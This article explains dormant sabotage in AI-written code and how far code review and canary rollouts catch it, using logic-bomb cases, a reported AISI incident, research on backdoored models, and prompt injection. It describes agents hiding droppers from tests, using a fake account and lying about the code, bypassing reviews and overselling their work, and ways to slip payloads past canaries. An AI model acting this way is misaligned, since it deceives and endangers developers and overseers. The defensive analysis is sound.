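# Catching dormant sabotage in AI-written code after deployment

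## What is dormant sabotage, and why can code review miss it?

Dormant sabotage is deliberately harmful code that stays inactive until some condition holds. Until then the program works normally, so people can read, test and deploy it without noticing anything wrong. Programmers have long called such code a logic bomb. Varine's *Harrison City man pleads guilty to 'logic bombing' Siemens software* describes a logic bomb as code that sets off a malicious function under certain conditions. The best-documented culprits are human employees and anonymous attackers. An AI coding agent, an AI model that writes, tests and submits code over many steps with little human input, could use the same technique. At some companies, AI now writes most of the new code.

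The usual defence is checkpoint review, in which a person or a program inspects finished work once before anyone accepts it. If sabotage passes review, other defences can still catch it or limit the harm after release. A company can give a new version to a few users first, monitor the software while it runs, search systems already in service for planted code, and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. How much these later defences matter depends on what review misses and why.

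### From author to production

A change to a program usually begins as an edited copy of a few files. The author, human or AI, submits the edits to the repository, the shared store of the project's code and its history. A reviewer reads the diff, a list of the lines added and removed, and approves it or asks for corrections. Around the same time, a server runs the project's automated tests, small programs that call parts of the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If the change passes review and the tests, the author merges it into the main version. A build system then turns the merged code into a release, and engineers deploy it to production, the live system that serves real users.

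Most review happens before code is merged, and some code gets much less of it than the rest. Nearly every project relies on packages, which are ready-made software written by outside developers. A programmer adds a package by putting its name and version number in a configuration file. The reviewer sees one new line and seldom opens the thousands of lines of code in the package.

AI's share of the code on this path has grown quickly. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* notes that human developers then review that code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than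 80% of the code its staff merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that line counts overstate the gain in productivity, but they are the right measure for review because somebody has to read the lines.

AI developers are hardly typical, and nobody has measured the share across the whole industry, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). It cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* uses a lower figure, 26.9% of production code, from data on 4.2 million developers between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure leaves out code that people wrote with AI assistance.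 It was up from 22% a quarter earlier, so the share is probably higher now.

### Triggers and payloads

Dormant sabotage has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the condition that activates the payload, such as a date, a count, an input or a remote command. The payload is the code that does the harm, for example by crashing the program, corrupting records, copying out secrets or letting an intruder in. Both can fit in a single "if" statement, with the trigger as its condition and the payload as its body.

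| Kind of trigger | Example | What a test would need to set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute date | The program shuts down on any day after 8 August 2027 | A system clock set past that date |
| Time since start | Commands begin to fail an hour after the program starts | A run of more than an hour |
| Count | The 50,000th invoice erases the customer list | 50,000 invoices |
| Environment | The payload runs only on machines with "prod" in their name | A test machine with such a name |
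| Secret input | A login form gives full access to anyone who types one particular string of 30 letters | The string |
| Remote command | The program downloads a settings file every night and runs any command in it | A command from the attacker during the test |
| Random chance | One request in a million returns another customer's record | Enough requests for the rare case to turn up |

A saboteur can use one trigger condition or combine several. The xz backdoor, which an engineer found in a Linux compression library in 2024, needed a secret input. SUNBURST, planted in network-management software in 2020, combined a waiting period with remote commands. Each added condition makes the sabotage less likely to activate by accident during testing.

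### Nine packages on NuGet

NuGet is the public registry from which programmers on Microsoft's .NET platform download packages. Socket, a company that sells tools for screening packages, reported nine malicious ones to the registry on 5 November 2025 and published its analysis the next day in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025). An account called shanhai666 had uploaded the nine in 2023 and 2024, along with three harmless packages that made the account look respectable. Users had downloaded the malicious packages 9,488 times.

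Eight of the nine were tools for working with databases, and they did what their descriptions promised. A programmer could use them to fetch records, page through results, group operations into transactions and keep logs. The harmful part came to about 20 lines among thousands. It relied on extension methods, a feature of the C# language that lets a programmer attach a new method to an existing type without altering that type's code. The packages attached a method named Exec to the database command type, and each time an application ran a query through it, the following happened:

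1. The method compared the current date with a date written into the code.
2. If that date still lay ahead, the method returned the command unchanged and the query went through.
3. If the date had passed, the method drew a random whole number from 1 to 99.
4. If the number was above 80, the method killed the entire application, with no warning and no entry in the error log.

The date was 8 August 2027 in one package for the SQL Server database, and 29 November 2028 in a second SQL Server package and in the versions for PostgreSQL and SQLite.

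Nineteen of the ninety-nine possible numbers exceed 80, so each query after the trigger date has a 19.2% chance of killing the application, which Pandya rounds to 20%. The chance of surviving *n* queries is 0.808 to the power *n*: about 34% after five queries, 12% after ten and 1.4% after twenty. Pandya estimates that an online shop with 100 queries a minute would go down in about three seconds. Pandya also argues that the randomness disguises the attack as ordinary crashes or failing hardware. The disguise can only be partial, because engineers would notice an application that crashes every few seconds, but the randomness does hide the cause. An engineer who repeats the query that seemed to bring the application down will see it succeed about four times out of five.

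The long delay probably helps the attacker more. Pandya notes that a developer who installed one of these packages in 2024 may well have changed jobs by 2028, and that the company would struggle to work out who installed it and when. But in *SANS Stormcast Monday, November 10th, 2025* (2025), a podcast from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, presenter Johannes Ullrich remarked that the delay was almost too long, because Socket found the packages before the database payloads could activate.

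The ninth package, Sharp7Extend, had a name imitating Sharp7, a legitimate library that .NET programs use to communicate with Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run machinery such as valves and production lines. It contained the complete, unmodified Sharp7 library and two added payloads. At each connection to a controller, one payload killed the application with the same probability as in the database packages. Its date test was reversed, so it is active from installation until 6 June 2028.

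The other payload interfered with the commands that write values to the controller. Each time the application started, the code set a timer to a random delay of 30 to 90 minutes. Every write succeeded until the timer ran out, and then about 80% failed silently. The application received a normal-looking result while the controller received nothing, so a machine part might not move, or a safety system might not engage. The source code made it look as if an encrypted configuration setting controlled the start time, but no such setting existed, and the code always fell back on the timer.

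Ullrich thought the delay was well chosen because it outlasts a quick trial in a sandbox (an isolated environment for trying out untrusted software), and a failure rate below 100% makes people suspect a faulty device. The timer also resets every time the application starts, so an engineer who restarts the application to investigate gets at least half an hour of correct behaviour.

The process-killing payload was much easier to notice. A test that called the affected method ten times would have had an 88% chance of crashing, which is hard to reconcile with Pandya's remark that developers who tried the package found it worked exactly as expected. An application that called the method ten times a minute would usually have crashed before the other payload's silent write failures began, so those failures would mainly have affected programs that open one connection and keep it open for hours.

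### Two insiders

David Tinley, a contract employee, wrote programs for Siemens in Monroeville, Pennsylvania. From about 2014 until May 2016, he inserted logic bombs that made his programs malfunction after a certain date, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019). Siemens did not know the cause and had Tinley fix each failure. SecurityWeek, citing the legal news service Law360, reported that the programs were spreadsheets for managing orders and that a password kept other people out of them. The security company Sophos, drawing on the same coverage, reported that Tinley fixed the failures by resetting the date.

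Then the spreadsheets failed while Tinley was away and Siemens had an urgent order to put through. He had to give the staff the password, and they discovered the logic bombs. His lawyer argued that he had been guarding his proprietary code and was not after money. A federal judge sentenced him to six months in prison and fined him $7,500.

Davis Lu was a software developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* does not name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing Cleveland.com, identifies it as the power-management firm Eaton. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and system access, Lu began to sabotage the company's systems. Some of his code crashed servers by creating new threads (parallel strands of work inside a program) and never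 ending them. He also wrote a kill switch that did nothing as long as his account was active in Active Directory, the system the company used to manage user accounts. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". On 9 September 2019 the company placed him on leave and asked for his laptop. His account was disabled, and the code locked out thousands of users around the world.

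After production servers crashed on or about 4 August 2019, the company looked for the cause and found unauthorised code on a server, according to the indictment summarised in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*. Engineers traced the code to Lu's user ID and to a server that only he could access, where they also found the kill switch, according to a court filing described in PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'*.

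No colleague read and approved the harmful lines in either case, so neither is a failure of code review. Tinley's spreadsheets were password-protected, and Lu's code ran on a machine that others could not access. Lu made little effort to disguise his work, and named another of his programs "Hakai", Japanese for "destruction", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*. The cases are better evidence of how dormant code comes to light when nobody has inspected it. Both companies found the code because something visibly broke, and at Siemens that took about two years of repeated failures. Court records cover only the saboteurs who were caught, so we can't tell from them how many others there were.

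### Why one inspection is not enough

Code review can miss dormant sabotage because the harm depends on conditions that arise after the review. A check of today's date against a stored one looks ordinary, since programs use such checks to expire subscriptions and end special offers. Lu's kill switch depended on the state of one user account. In Sharp7Extend, the start of the write failures depended on whether a configuration setting was missing, which a reviewer could have found out only by checking the installed system as well as the code. An author can also split the harmful logic across several changes that each look reasonable alone. One change adds a general-purpose function for shutting down a process, another adds a date check for some plausible reason, and a later one connects them.

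Automated tests check only the paths they run, where a path is the sequence of instructions a program executes for a given input in a given situation. A test suite that ran with the clock showing 2025 never entered the branch reserved for dates after August 2027. Testers can set the clock forward, which is an easy and sensible precaution against date triggers, but this doesn't help them find a secret input. A string of 30 random letters has 26 to the power 30 possible values, or roughly 3 followed by 42 zeros, so testers have practically no chance of finding the right one by accident.

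A payload with a random trigger can stay silent in testing and still fire in use, because a live service handles far more requests than a test suite. If the payload fires with probability *p* at each request, its chance of firing at least once in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a million, a test suite that makes 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of setting it off, while a live service with a million requests a day has a 63% chance on its first day.

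Coverage tools list the lines that no test has executed, which could expose a payload. But large projects leave a lot of code unexecuted, much of it for handling rare errors, so a few more such lines do not stand out. An AI coding agent also often writes the tests for its own code, so a harmful agent could supply tests that all pass without ever activating the trigger.

Reviewers also have limited time. A reviewer with an hour for a large change mostly checks whether the code does its job and fits the rest of the project, and working code that contains sabotage passes both checks. Twenty harmful lines in a package of two thousand are 1% of the text, and they need not look broken. AI makes the shortage of review time worse, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it.

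Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found signs of such a bottleneck across the software industry, where large gains from AI in writing code shrink considerably before they reach released software. The working paper estimates the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, replacement is impossible, and a value as low as 0.25 means that extra AI effort achieves little unless human effort grows too. The paper is about productivity and does not measure security, but an obvious way for a team to release more software with the same number of reviewers is to read each change less carefully.

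### What review does well

Code review is still useful. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its codebase. In a retrospective check, the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents before they reached production, even though capable engineers had written the code. It would still have missed about two thirds. The bugs were also accidental, so the result is little evidence of how well review catches code that someone has deliberately hidden.

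Code review should have a better chance of catching crude sabotage. An unexplained command to kill the whole process looks suspicious in a database tool, especially next to a fixed date and a random number, and a reviewer who notices it can refuse the change until the author explains it. Programs can search for the same combinations. Socket's AI scanner flagged the malicious code in Sharp7Extend, and Pandya recommends checking packages for time-based logic and random execution before merging them. The nine packages had been public for about one to three years by the time they were discovered, but reading the code still exposed the database payloads well before their trigger dates, when they could not yet have caused a crash.

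When a saboteur knows that someone else will review every line, they also have to write a payload that passes for ordinary code and have a believable reason for its presence. Tinley and Lu didn't have to do either. Sophos says that peer review and frequent testing are worth having for other reasons, and that they also give a company a better chance of catching saboteurs.

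## What is known about AI agents planting harmful code?

An AI coding agent could plant harmful code for three reasons. The harm might serve a goal the model is pursuing, either one of its own or a badly specified task. An outsider might have corrupted the model during training so that it misbehaves when it encounters a trigger. Or a sound model might follow malicious instructions that someone hid in the text it reads while working. The resulting code could look the same in every case.

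The most direct evidence concerns badly specified tasks. In two cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents attacked real software projects and registries while trying to complete an exercise. The evidence below on corrupted and misled models comes from attacks that researchers staged.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced AI models can do. In late July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs by seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking activity. The public cannot use the models in that configuration.

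In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against using these figures to compare the two models, because AISI has not established that they worked under matching conditions. The runs were also not independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that other agents had left behind.

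Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that the most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms from the fictional exercise, and chance matches led it to a real open-source project unrelated to AISI. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine inside the simulated network would automatically download the project's next release, and that it could take over the machine by getting malicious code into that release.

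The agent then submitted a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainer can accept or refuse. It contained a working bug fix and a hidden dropper, a small program that downloads and runs further code. The agent wrote the malicious code so that it would not run in the project's automated tests. According to The Hacker News, if the maintainer had accepted the pull request, it would have compromised anyone developing the project and anyone who later downloaded its installers.

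Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, was looking for projects to contribute to when he found the pull request for myNetwork, a network-scanning program. He posted a public warning that the pull request contained malware, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026). The agent denied this and created a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, to vouch for the code. Demir said the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly, but he checked the code with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons". By then the agent had edited its earlier posts and rewritten the commit history, which is a problem for anyone who later relies on such records.

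The agent also sent messages to real people and left hidden instructions for other developers' coding assistants. In a separate run, Mythos 5 put malicious package files into repositories that Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updating service, was processing. Gooding reports that the code ran inside at least 53 of GitHub's containers, though AISI found no sign that it had compromised the underlying systems.

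On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the pull request, ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI says the alert came from general monitoring, and a monitor built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

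AISI believes the agent did all this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive people or said which uses of the internet were off limits. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, an error in the prompt also ruled out the machine that the agent was supposed to attack first. That error cannot be the whole explanation, since AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

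AISI saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was still in a fictional test. It found no evidence that the events caused real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

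The incident is good evidence that a current model can, without being asked, write code that stays inactive under test and hide it behind a useful change. It is weaker evidence about long dormancy, because the agent was trying to get access to one machine as soon as the next release came out, and a payload that waited for months would not have helped.

### A malicious package that real systems installed

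In a second case, nobody reviewed the code before it ran. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each time, the model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded three versions of a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. One leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's database.

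Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To test how much that belief mattered, Anthropic reran the model from various points in the session and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes the behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning, and found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned exercise. In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

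Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found no other incident as severe. That is reassuring about attacks over the internet, but the search could have missed a backdoor that an agent wrote into an ordinary program. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which such a backdoor might not contain, and passed only 9.2 million transcripts on for closer inspection.

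### Models that an outsider has corrupted

A company may receive a corrupted model even if it trusts the model's developer. Many coding agents run on models that someone has adapted through post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a general model particular skills. An attacker can tamper with the examples used at this stage or publish a doctored copy of the finished model.

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft's security research group and its AI Red Team, report in *Trained to betray* that attacks on coding agents through poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run commands on someone else's machine. This danger differs somewhat from dormant sabotage in a product because the first victim is whoever runs the agent. However, an attacker who controls a developer's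 machine could go on to alter the code there.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose it. It also cites earlier work in which Anthropic tried a range of safety training methods on backdoored models and failed to remove the hidden behaviour. A company that downloads a suspect model therefore cannot count on further training to remove a backdoor.

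Inspecting the model itself is a more promising defence, at least against one kind of tampering. In a separate Microsoft study, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers turned a capable agent into a saboteur by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside the network, and found that frontier AI agents could identify the anomalous edits. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Poisoned post-training may be harder to detect because it can spread small changes across a large part of the network. Companies can also reduce the risk by checking where their models and training data come from.

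*Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a similar attack by other researchers, who put backdoors in two small Qwen models and tested them inside Claude Code, Codex and Pi. These programs let a model edit files and run commands. The researchers chose small models because they run on ordinary hardware, which makes them attractive to users and practical for an attacker to modify. To judge how well the backdoors stayed hidden, they compared the backdoored models' scores on normal coding tasks with those of clean versions.

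*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) comes closer to sabotage of the finished product. It concerns self-improving agents, which attempt a set of test problems, study the results and then modify themselves. The researchers wrote poisoned test sets designed to teach such agents to write insecure code. The attack counts as successful if a later version of the agent writes vulnerable code on a neutral task unrelated to the poisoned tests. Case studies with three such agents showed that the attack was feasible. Users of such an agent might never see the test set that corrupted it.

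### Agents misled by what they read

A sound model can still do harm if it mistakes an attacker's text for legitimate instructions or information. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Coding agents are exposed to it because they read a lot of text written by strangers, including bug reports, documentation and proposed changes. The AISI incident included an example in which the attacker was itself an AI agent, Mythos 5, which left hidden instructions for other coding assistants.

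One version of the attack targets code review. Many projects now let an agent review pull requests and merge the ones it approves. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates that an attacker can plant false information in a pull request so that the agent merges a malicious change as if it had reviewed it and found it harmless. According to the paper, the agents at risk include Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The harmful code then enters the project recorded as approved, although no human or AI has examined it.

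Attackers can also target skills, which are packages of instructions and files that users add to an agent to teach it a task. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) reports tests of 1,070 poisoned samples on eight combinations of agent software and model. Every combination executed at least some of the payloads, but in Claude Code, the best defended system, only one sample got past all three models tested. However, an attacker who can publish many skills needs only a few to work.

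Commercial products have had weaknesses of this kind too. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports that a Claude Code tool for automating work on GitHub could expose a project's secrets, such as passwords and access keys, when it processed untrusted text. An attacker with the right key might be able to change the project's code without persuading an agent to write anything.

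### Ordinary coding sessions

Tests with the safeguards off and staged attacks reveal little about how agents behave in ordinary use. An analysis of 8,600 real coding sessions provides some evidence. The researchers used one AI model to look for misbehaviour and a second to challenge every case the first marked as severe. In 1.9% of the sessions from a public dataset, they found that the agent had seriously weakened or bypassed a review or monitoring process without the user's permission. In 1.8% of sessions, they found severe overselling, in which the agent gave a false or misleading account of its work.

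The agents mostly seemed overeager, and often reasoned that a check was unnecessary for a small change, so neither figure is a rate of sabotage. Sessions from a single user made up almost half of the severe cases of bypassed checks, possibly because that user's unusually detailed review rules gave the agents more rules to break. The rate for a typical user could be lower.

These cases are still relevant to dormant sabotage, because some of the agents merged code without authorisation or claimed that a review had passed when it had not. If the 1.9% rate applied to a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day, it would see about 19 severe cases of bypassed checks each day. Most of the code involved would probably be harmless, but some would reach production without the review the company believes it had, and a harmful change could get through the same way.

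### What Anthropic's risk reports say

Anthropic has published several estimates of the risk that its own models will commit sabotage. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 considered whether models that write large amounts of critical code might insert security vulnerabilities and exploit them. It rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the rating, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is weak evidence against dormant sabotage, which would cause no visible harm until it was triggered.

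Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview lists "code backdoors to help future misaligned models" among its risk pathways. Such a backdoor would be a clear case of dormant sabotage, because it would do nothing until a later model used it. The model that wrote it would gain nothing in the meantime and would have no reason to touch it again.

Anthropic's August 2026 report still lists that pathway as one of eight. It also raises the rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. The ratings concern catastrophic outcomes, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to plant something smaller in an ordinary software company's products.

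*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a detailed commentary on the August report, says that most of the report's argument depends on Anthropic's view that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". This term means the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If that view is right, sabotage would normally leave traces. Anthropic has seen none, which would then be evidence that sabotage is rare. The commentary calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy". The report covers the situation up to 15 July 2026, and Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of the AISI incident when it published the report.

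Another part of the argument is that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, which gives monitoring several chances to catch it. As a hypothetical example, if monitoring had a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of twenty. A model that planted one backdoor and then stopped would have only a 10% chance of being caught. The argument is therefore stronger for repeated misbehaviour than for a single well-placed piece of dormant code.

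### An audit that caught overt saboteurs

Before releasing a model, Anthropic audits it for signs of misalignment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a light version of that audit would catch a saboteur. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless models for comparison. An automated agent then produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor, who did not know which models were which, had two hours to read the results.

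The human auditor classified all five correctly, and put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97%. The automated agent on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but lost them when it averaged scores and wrote summaries across thousands of others. The auditor found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

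The researchers call these saboteurs overt because they did not train them to hide from an audit. A concealed saboteur might make only mistakes that look honest, so that no single conversation would be incriminating. It might recognise an audit and behave well until it was certain that it was doing real work. It might also limit its sabotage to a narrower setting. The trained models were easier to catch because they misbehaved in some coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues say their automated auditors have not yet been effective at the statistical comparisons that might reveal a pattern of subtle failures.

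Dormant sabotage is also harder for an auditor to recognise than an overt act such as deleting a folder of data. If a model writes a plausible function with a hidden trigger, the auditor has to find the trigger by reading the code, as an ordinary code reviewer would.

### The missing case

There appears to be no public record of an AI agent that planted long-dormant sabotage in production on its own initiative. The maintainer rejected the malicious code in the AISI incident, and the PyPI package did its damage soon after installation. Researchers built the corrupted models and the poisoned skills. The agents that skipped checks in ordinary sessions usually did so to finish sooner.

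As with human saboteurs, the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists. Banerjee points out that victims of sabotage operations in general are reluctant to admit a compromise, and attackers have no reason to advertise it. There has also been little time to discover a case. The malicious NuGet packages were public for one to three years before anyone reported them, and much of the code that AI agents have written is newer than that. Even if an engineer did find a hidden payload in AI-written code, they would need more evidence to establish that the model had planted it unprompted and that no outsider had corrupted or misled the model.

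## What can a staged rollout catch?

A staged rollout can catch harmful code that activates while only a small part of production is running it. Engineers release the new version to a growing share of users or machines, starting with a group called the canary, and check it at each step. Companies use canaries mainly to catch accidental bugs, many of which show up within minutes, but a saboteur can choose a trigger that will not occur until the rollout is over.

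### A canary release, step by step

The details differ between companies, but a canary release usually goes like this:

1. Engineers start a few copies of the program with the new version, next to the copies that run the old one.
2. A load balancer, the component that distributes incoming requests, sends a small share of them to the new version.
3. Both versions serve real users at the same time, while a monitoring system records how many requests fail, how long the answers take, how much memory each copy uses and how often it crashes.
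4. A program compares the two sets of measurements.
5. If the new version does clearly worse, the deployment system withdraws it and the old version takes back all the traffic. If not, the share rises and the comparison starts again, until the new version serves everyone.

Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a version that fails 20% of requests. If engineers release it to everyone at once, a fifth of all requests fail. If they first release it as a canary, which receives only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. A twentieth as many requests fail while the engineers find out what is wrong.

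The small canary also makes the fault harder to see, because a service may reach a 1% overall error rate for many other reasons. Engineers have to split the measurements by version to see that the error rate is 20% on the canary and almost zero elsewhere.

The two versions should also run side by side. If engineers replace the old version completely and compare Monday's figures with Sunday's, they may only be measuring the difference between a working day and a weekend. Even versions running side by side can differ for reasons unrelated to the change in code, since a newly started program has not yet filled its caches (stores of recently used data). In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley therefore advise starting fresh copies of the old version at the same time as the canary and using those as the baseline.

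### What CloudKitchens caught and missed

CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders in real time, built its own canary system after bad deployments triggered well over 75% of its outages. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that the system blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. Over 80% of the company's service releases now go through it.

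The system first relied on the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the measurements from both versions together and checks whether one version's measurements rank higher than chance would explain. It produced fewer false alarms than the alternatives CloudKitchens tried. The company later added Fisher's exact test for proportions, such as the share of requests that fail, because it works better on small samples.

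Fisher's test calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if the version made no difference. Suppose the canary and the baseline each handle 100 requests, and five requests fail, all on the canary. The probability of all five landing there by chance is about 3%, so engineers have good reason to suspect the new version. If only one request fails, also on the canary, the probability is 50% and the test gives them no reason to suspect it. A payload that fires once during a canary release may therefore be dismissed as noise, unless the failure is dramatic enough that somebody investigates it individually.

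The first design caught crashes, slow responses and failed requests, but it had several gaps:

- When a programmer accidentally deleted an endpoint (an address through which other programs call the service), the canary produced no measurements for it, so there was nothing to compare.
- When a release changed a data format in a way the old version could not read, the canary had the lower error rate, because only the new version understood the new data.
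- For a service that ran on two copies, adding one canary copy and one baseline copy meant sending 25% of the traffic to untested code.
- Unreliable metrics caused many needless rollbacks, which annoyed the engineers.

CloudKitchens began to track whole business operations across several services, which exposed the first two kinds of failure. It also connected the canary to the load balancer so that the canary's share of traffic no longer depended on the number of copies. To deal with the unreliable metrics, it let only checks with a good record trigger automatic rollback. The system caught 82% more bad releases in the third quarter than in the second, while canary releases grew by 28%, so it caught about 42% more per release.

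Larger companies report similar benefits. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that Google's internal canary service evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day and has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. The navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that watches rollouts in Microsoft's Azure cloud. In eight months, the system caught 155 critical failures in the software underneath customers' virtual machines, and no bad rollout of that software caused a major outage.

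These results are impressive against accidental faults, but they are much weaker evidence that a staged rollout would catch sabotage. Accidental faults usually appear early. Li and colleagues note that most catastrophic problems in Azure occur within an hour of the rollout. But a saboteur who knows how long the company watches a new version can delay the sabotage for longer than that.

### The chance that a payload fires

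The formula for random triggers in testing also applies to a canary. If each request sets off the payload with probability *q*, the chance that it fires at least once in *n* independent requests is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Both the trigger and the payload affect *q*. If one request in a thousand meets the trigger condition and the payload then fires half the time, *q* is 0.0005.

A payload that is already active and fires on 20% of requests (about the rate in the NuGet database packages after their trigger dates) has a 99% chance of firing within 21 requests. Any canary that receives real traffic will trigger it almost immediately, and the failures will continue, so the statistical test will soon have plenty of data.

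If one request in a million meets the trigger condition and the payload fires every time, a canary that handles 100,000 requests has only a 9.5% chance of setting it off. A 95% chance requires about three million requests. In a service with a million requests a day, a canary with 5% of the traffic would need about 60 days to handle that many.

If the trigger is a date that hasn't arrived yet, *q* is zero, and the formula gives 1 − 1ⁿ = 0 for any *n*. Sending the canary more requests therefore doesn't improve its chance of catching the sabotage.

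Some companies set a minimum amount of traffic before a release can proceed. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* quotes an Amazon rule requiring at least 100 requests to a given function. By the same formula, 100 requests give a 95% chance of triggering a payload only if it fires on at least about 3% of requests. The rule makes sense for checking that a new function works at all, but a saboteur could make the payload fire far less often.

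The payload must also affect something the company measures. Google says that its analysis of canaries concerns availability and does not cover incidents such as a data leak. Code that copies out a customer's records while answering the request correctly may leave the error rate, response time and crash count unchanged, so it could pass the canary even if it ran on every request.

A saboteur can also keep a visible payload below the alarm threshold. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a check that accepts an error rate of up to 1%. A payload that made 0.5% of requests fail would pass this check, but comparing the new version with the old one might reveal it, given enough traffic. At Meta, the owners of each service keep their checks under version control. An AI coding agent that can read the repository where a company keeps such checks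 can learn the thresholds.

Stricter thresholds can catch more problems, but they also raise more false alarms. KL and colleagues found that engineers stop investigating alerts from a check that often fires without cause. Meta spent a year reducing its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by letting engineers replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data. Google's canary service learns what is normal from earlier releases, so if engineers keep retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually stops flagging it.

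### When the code wakes after the rollout

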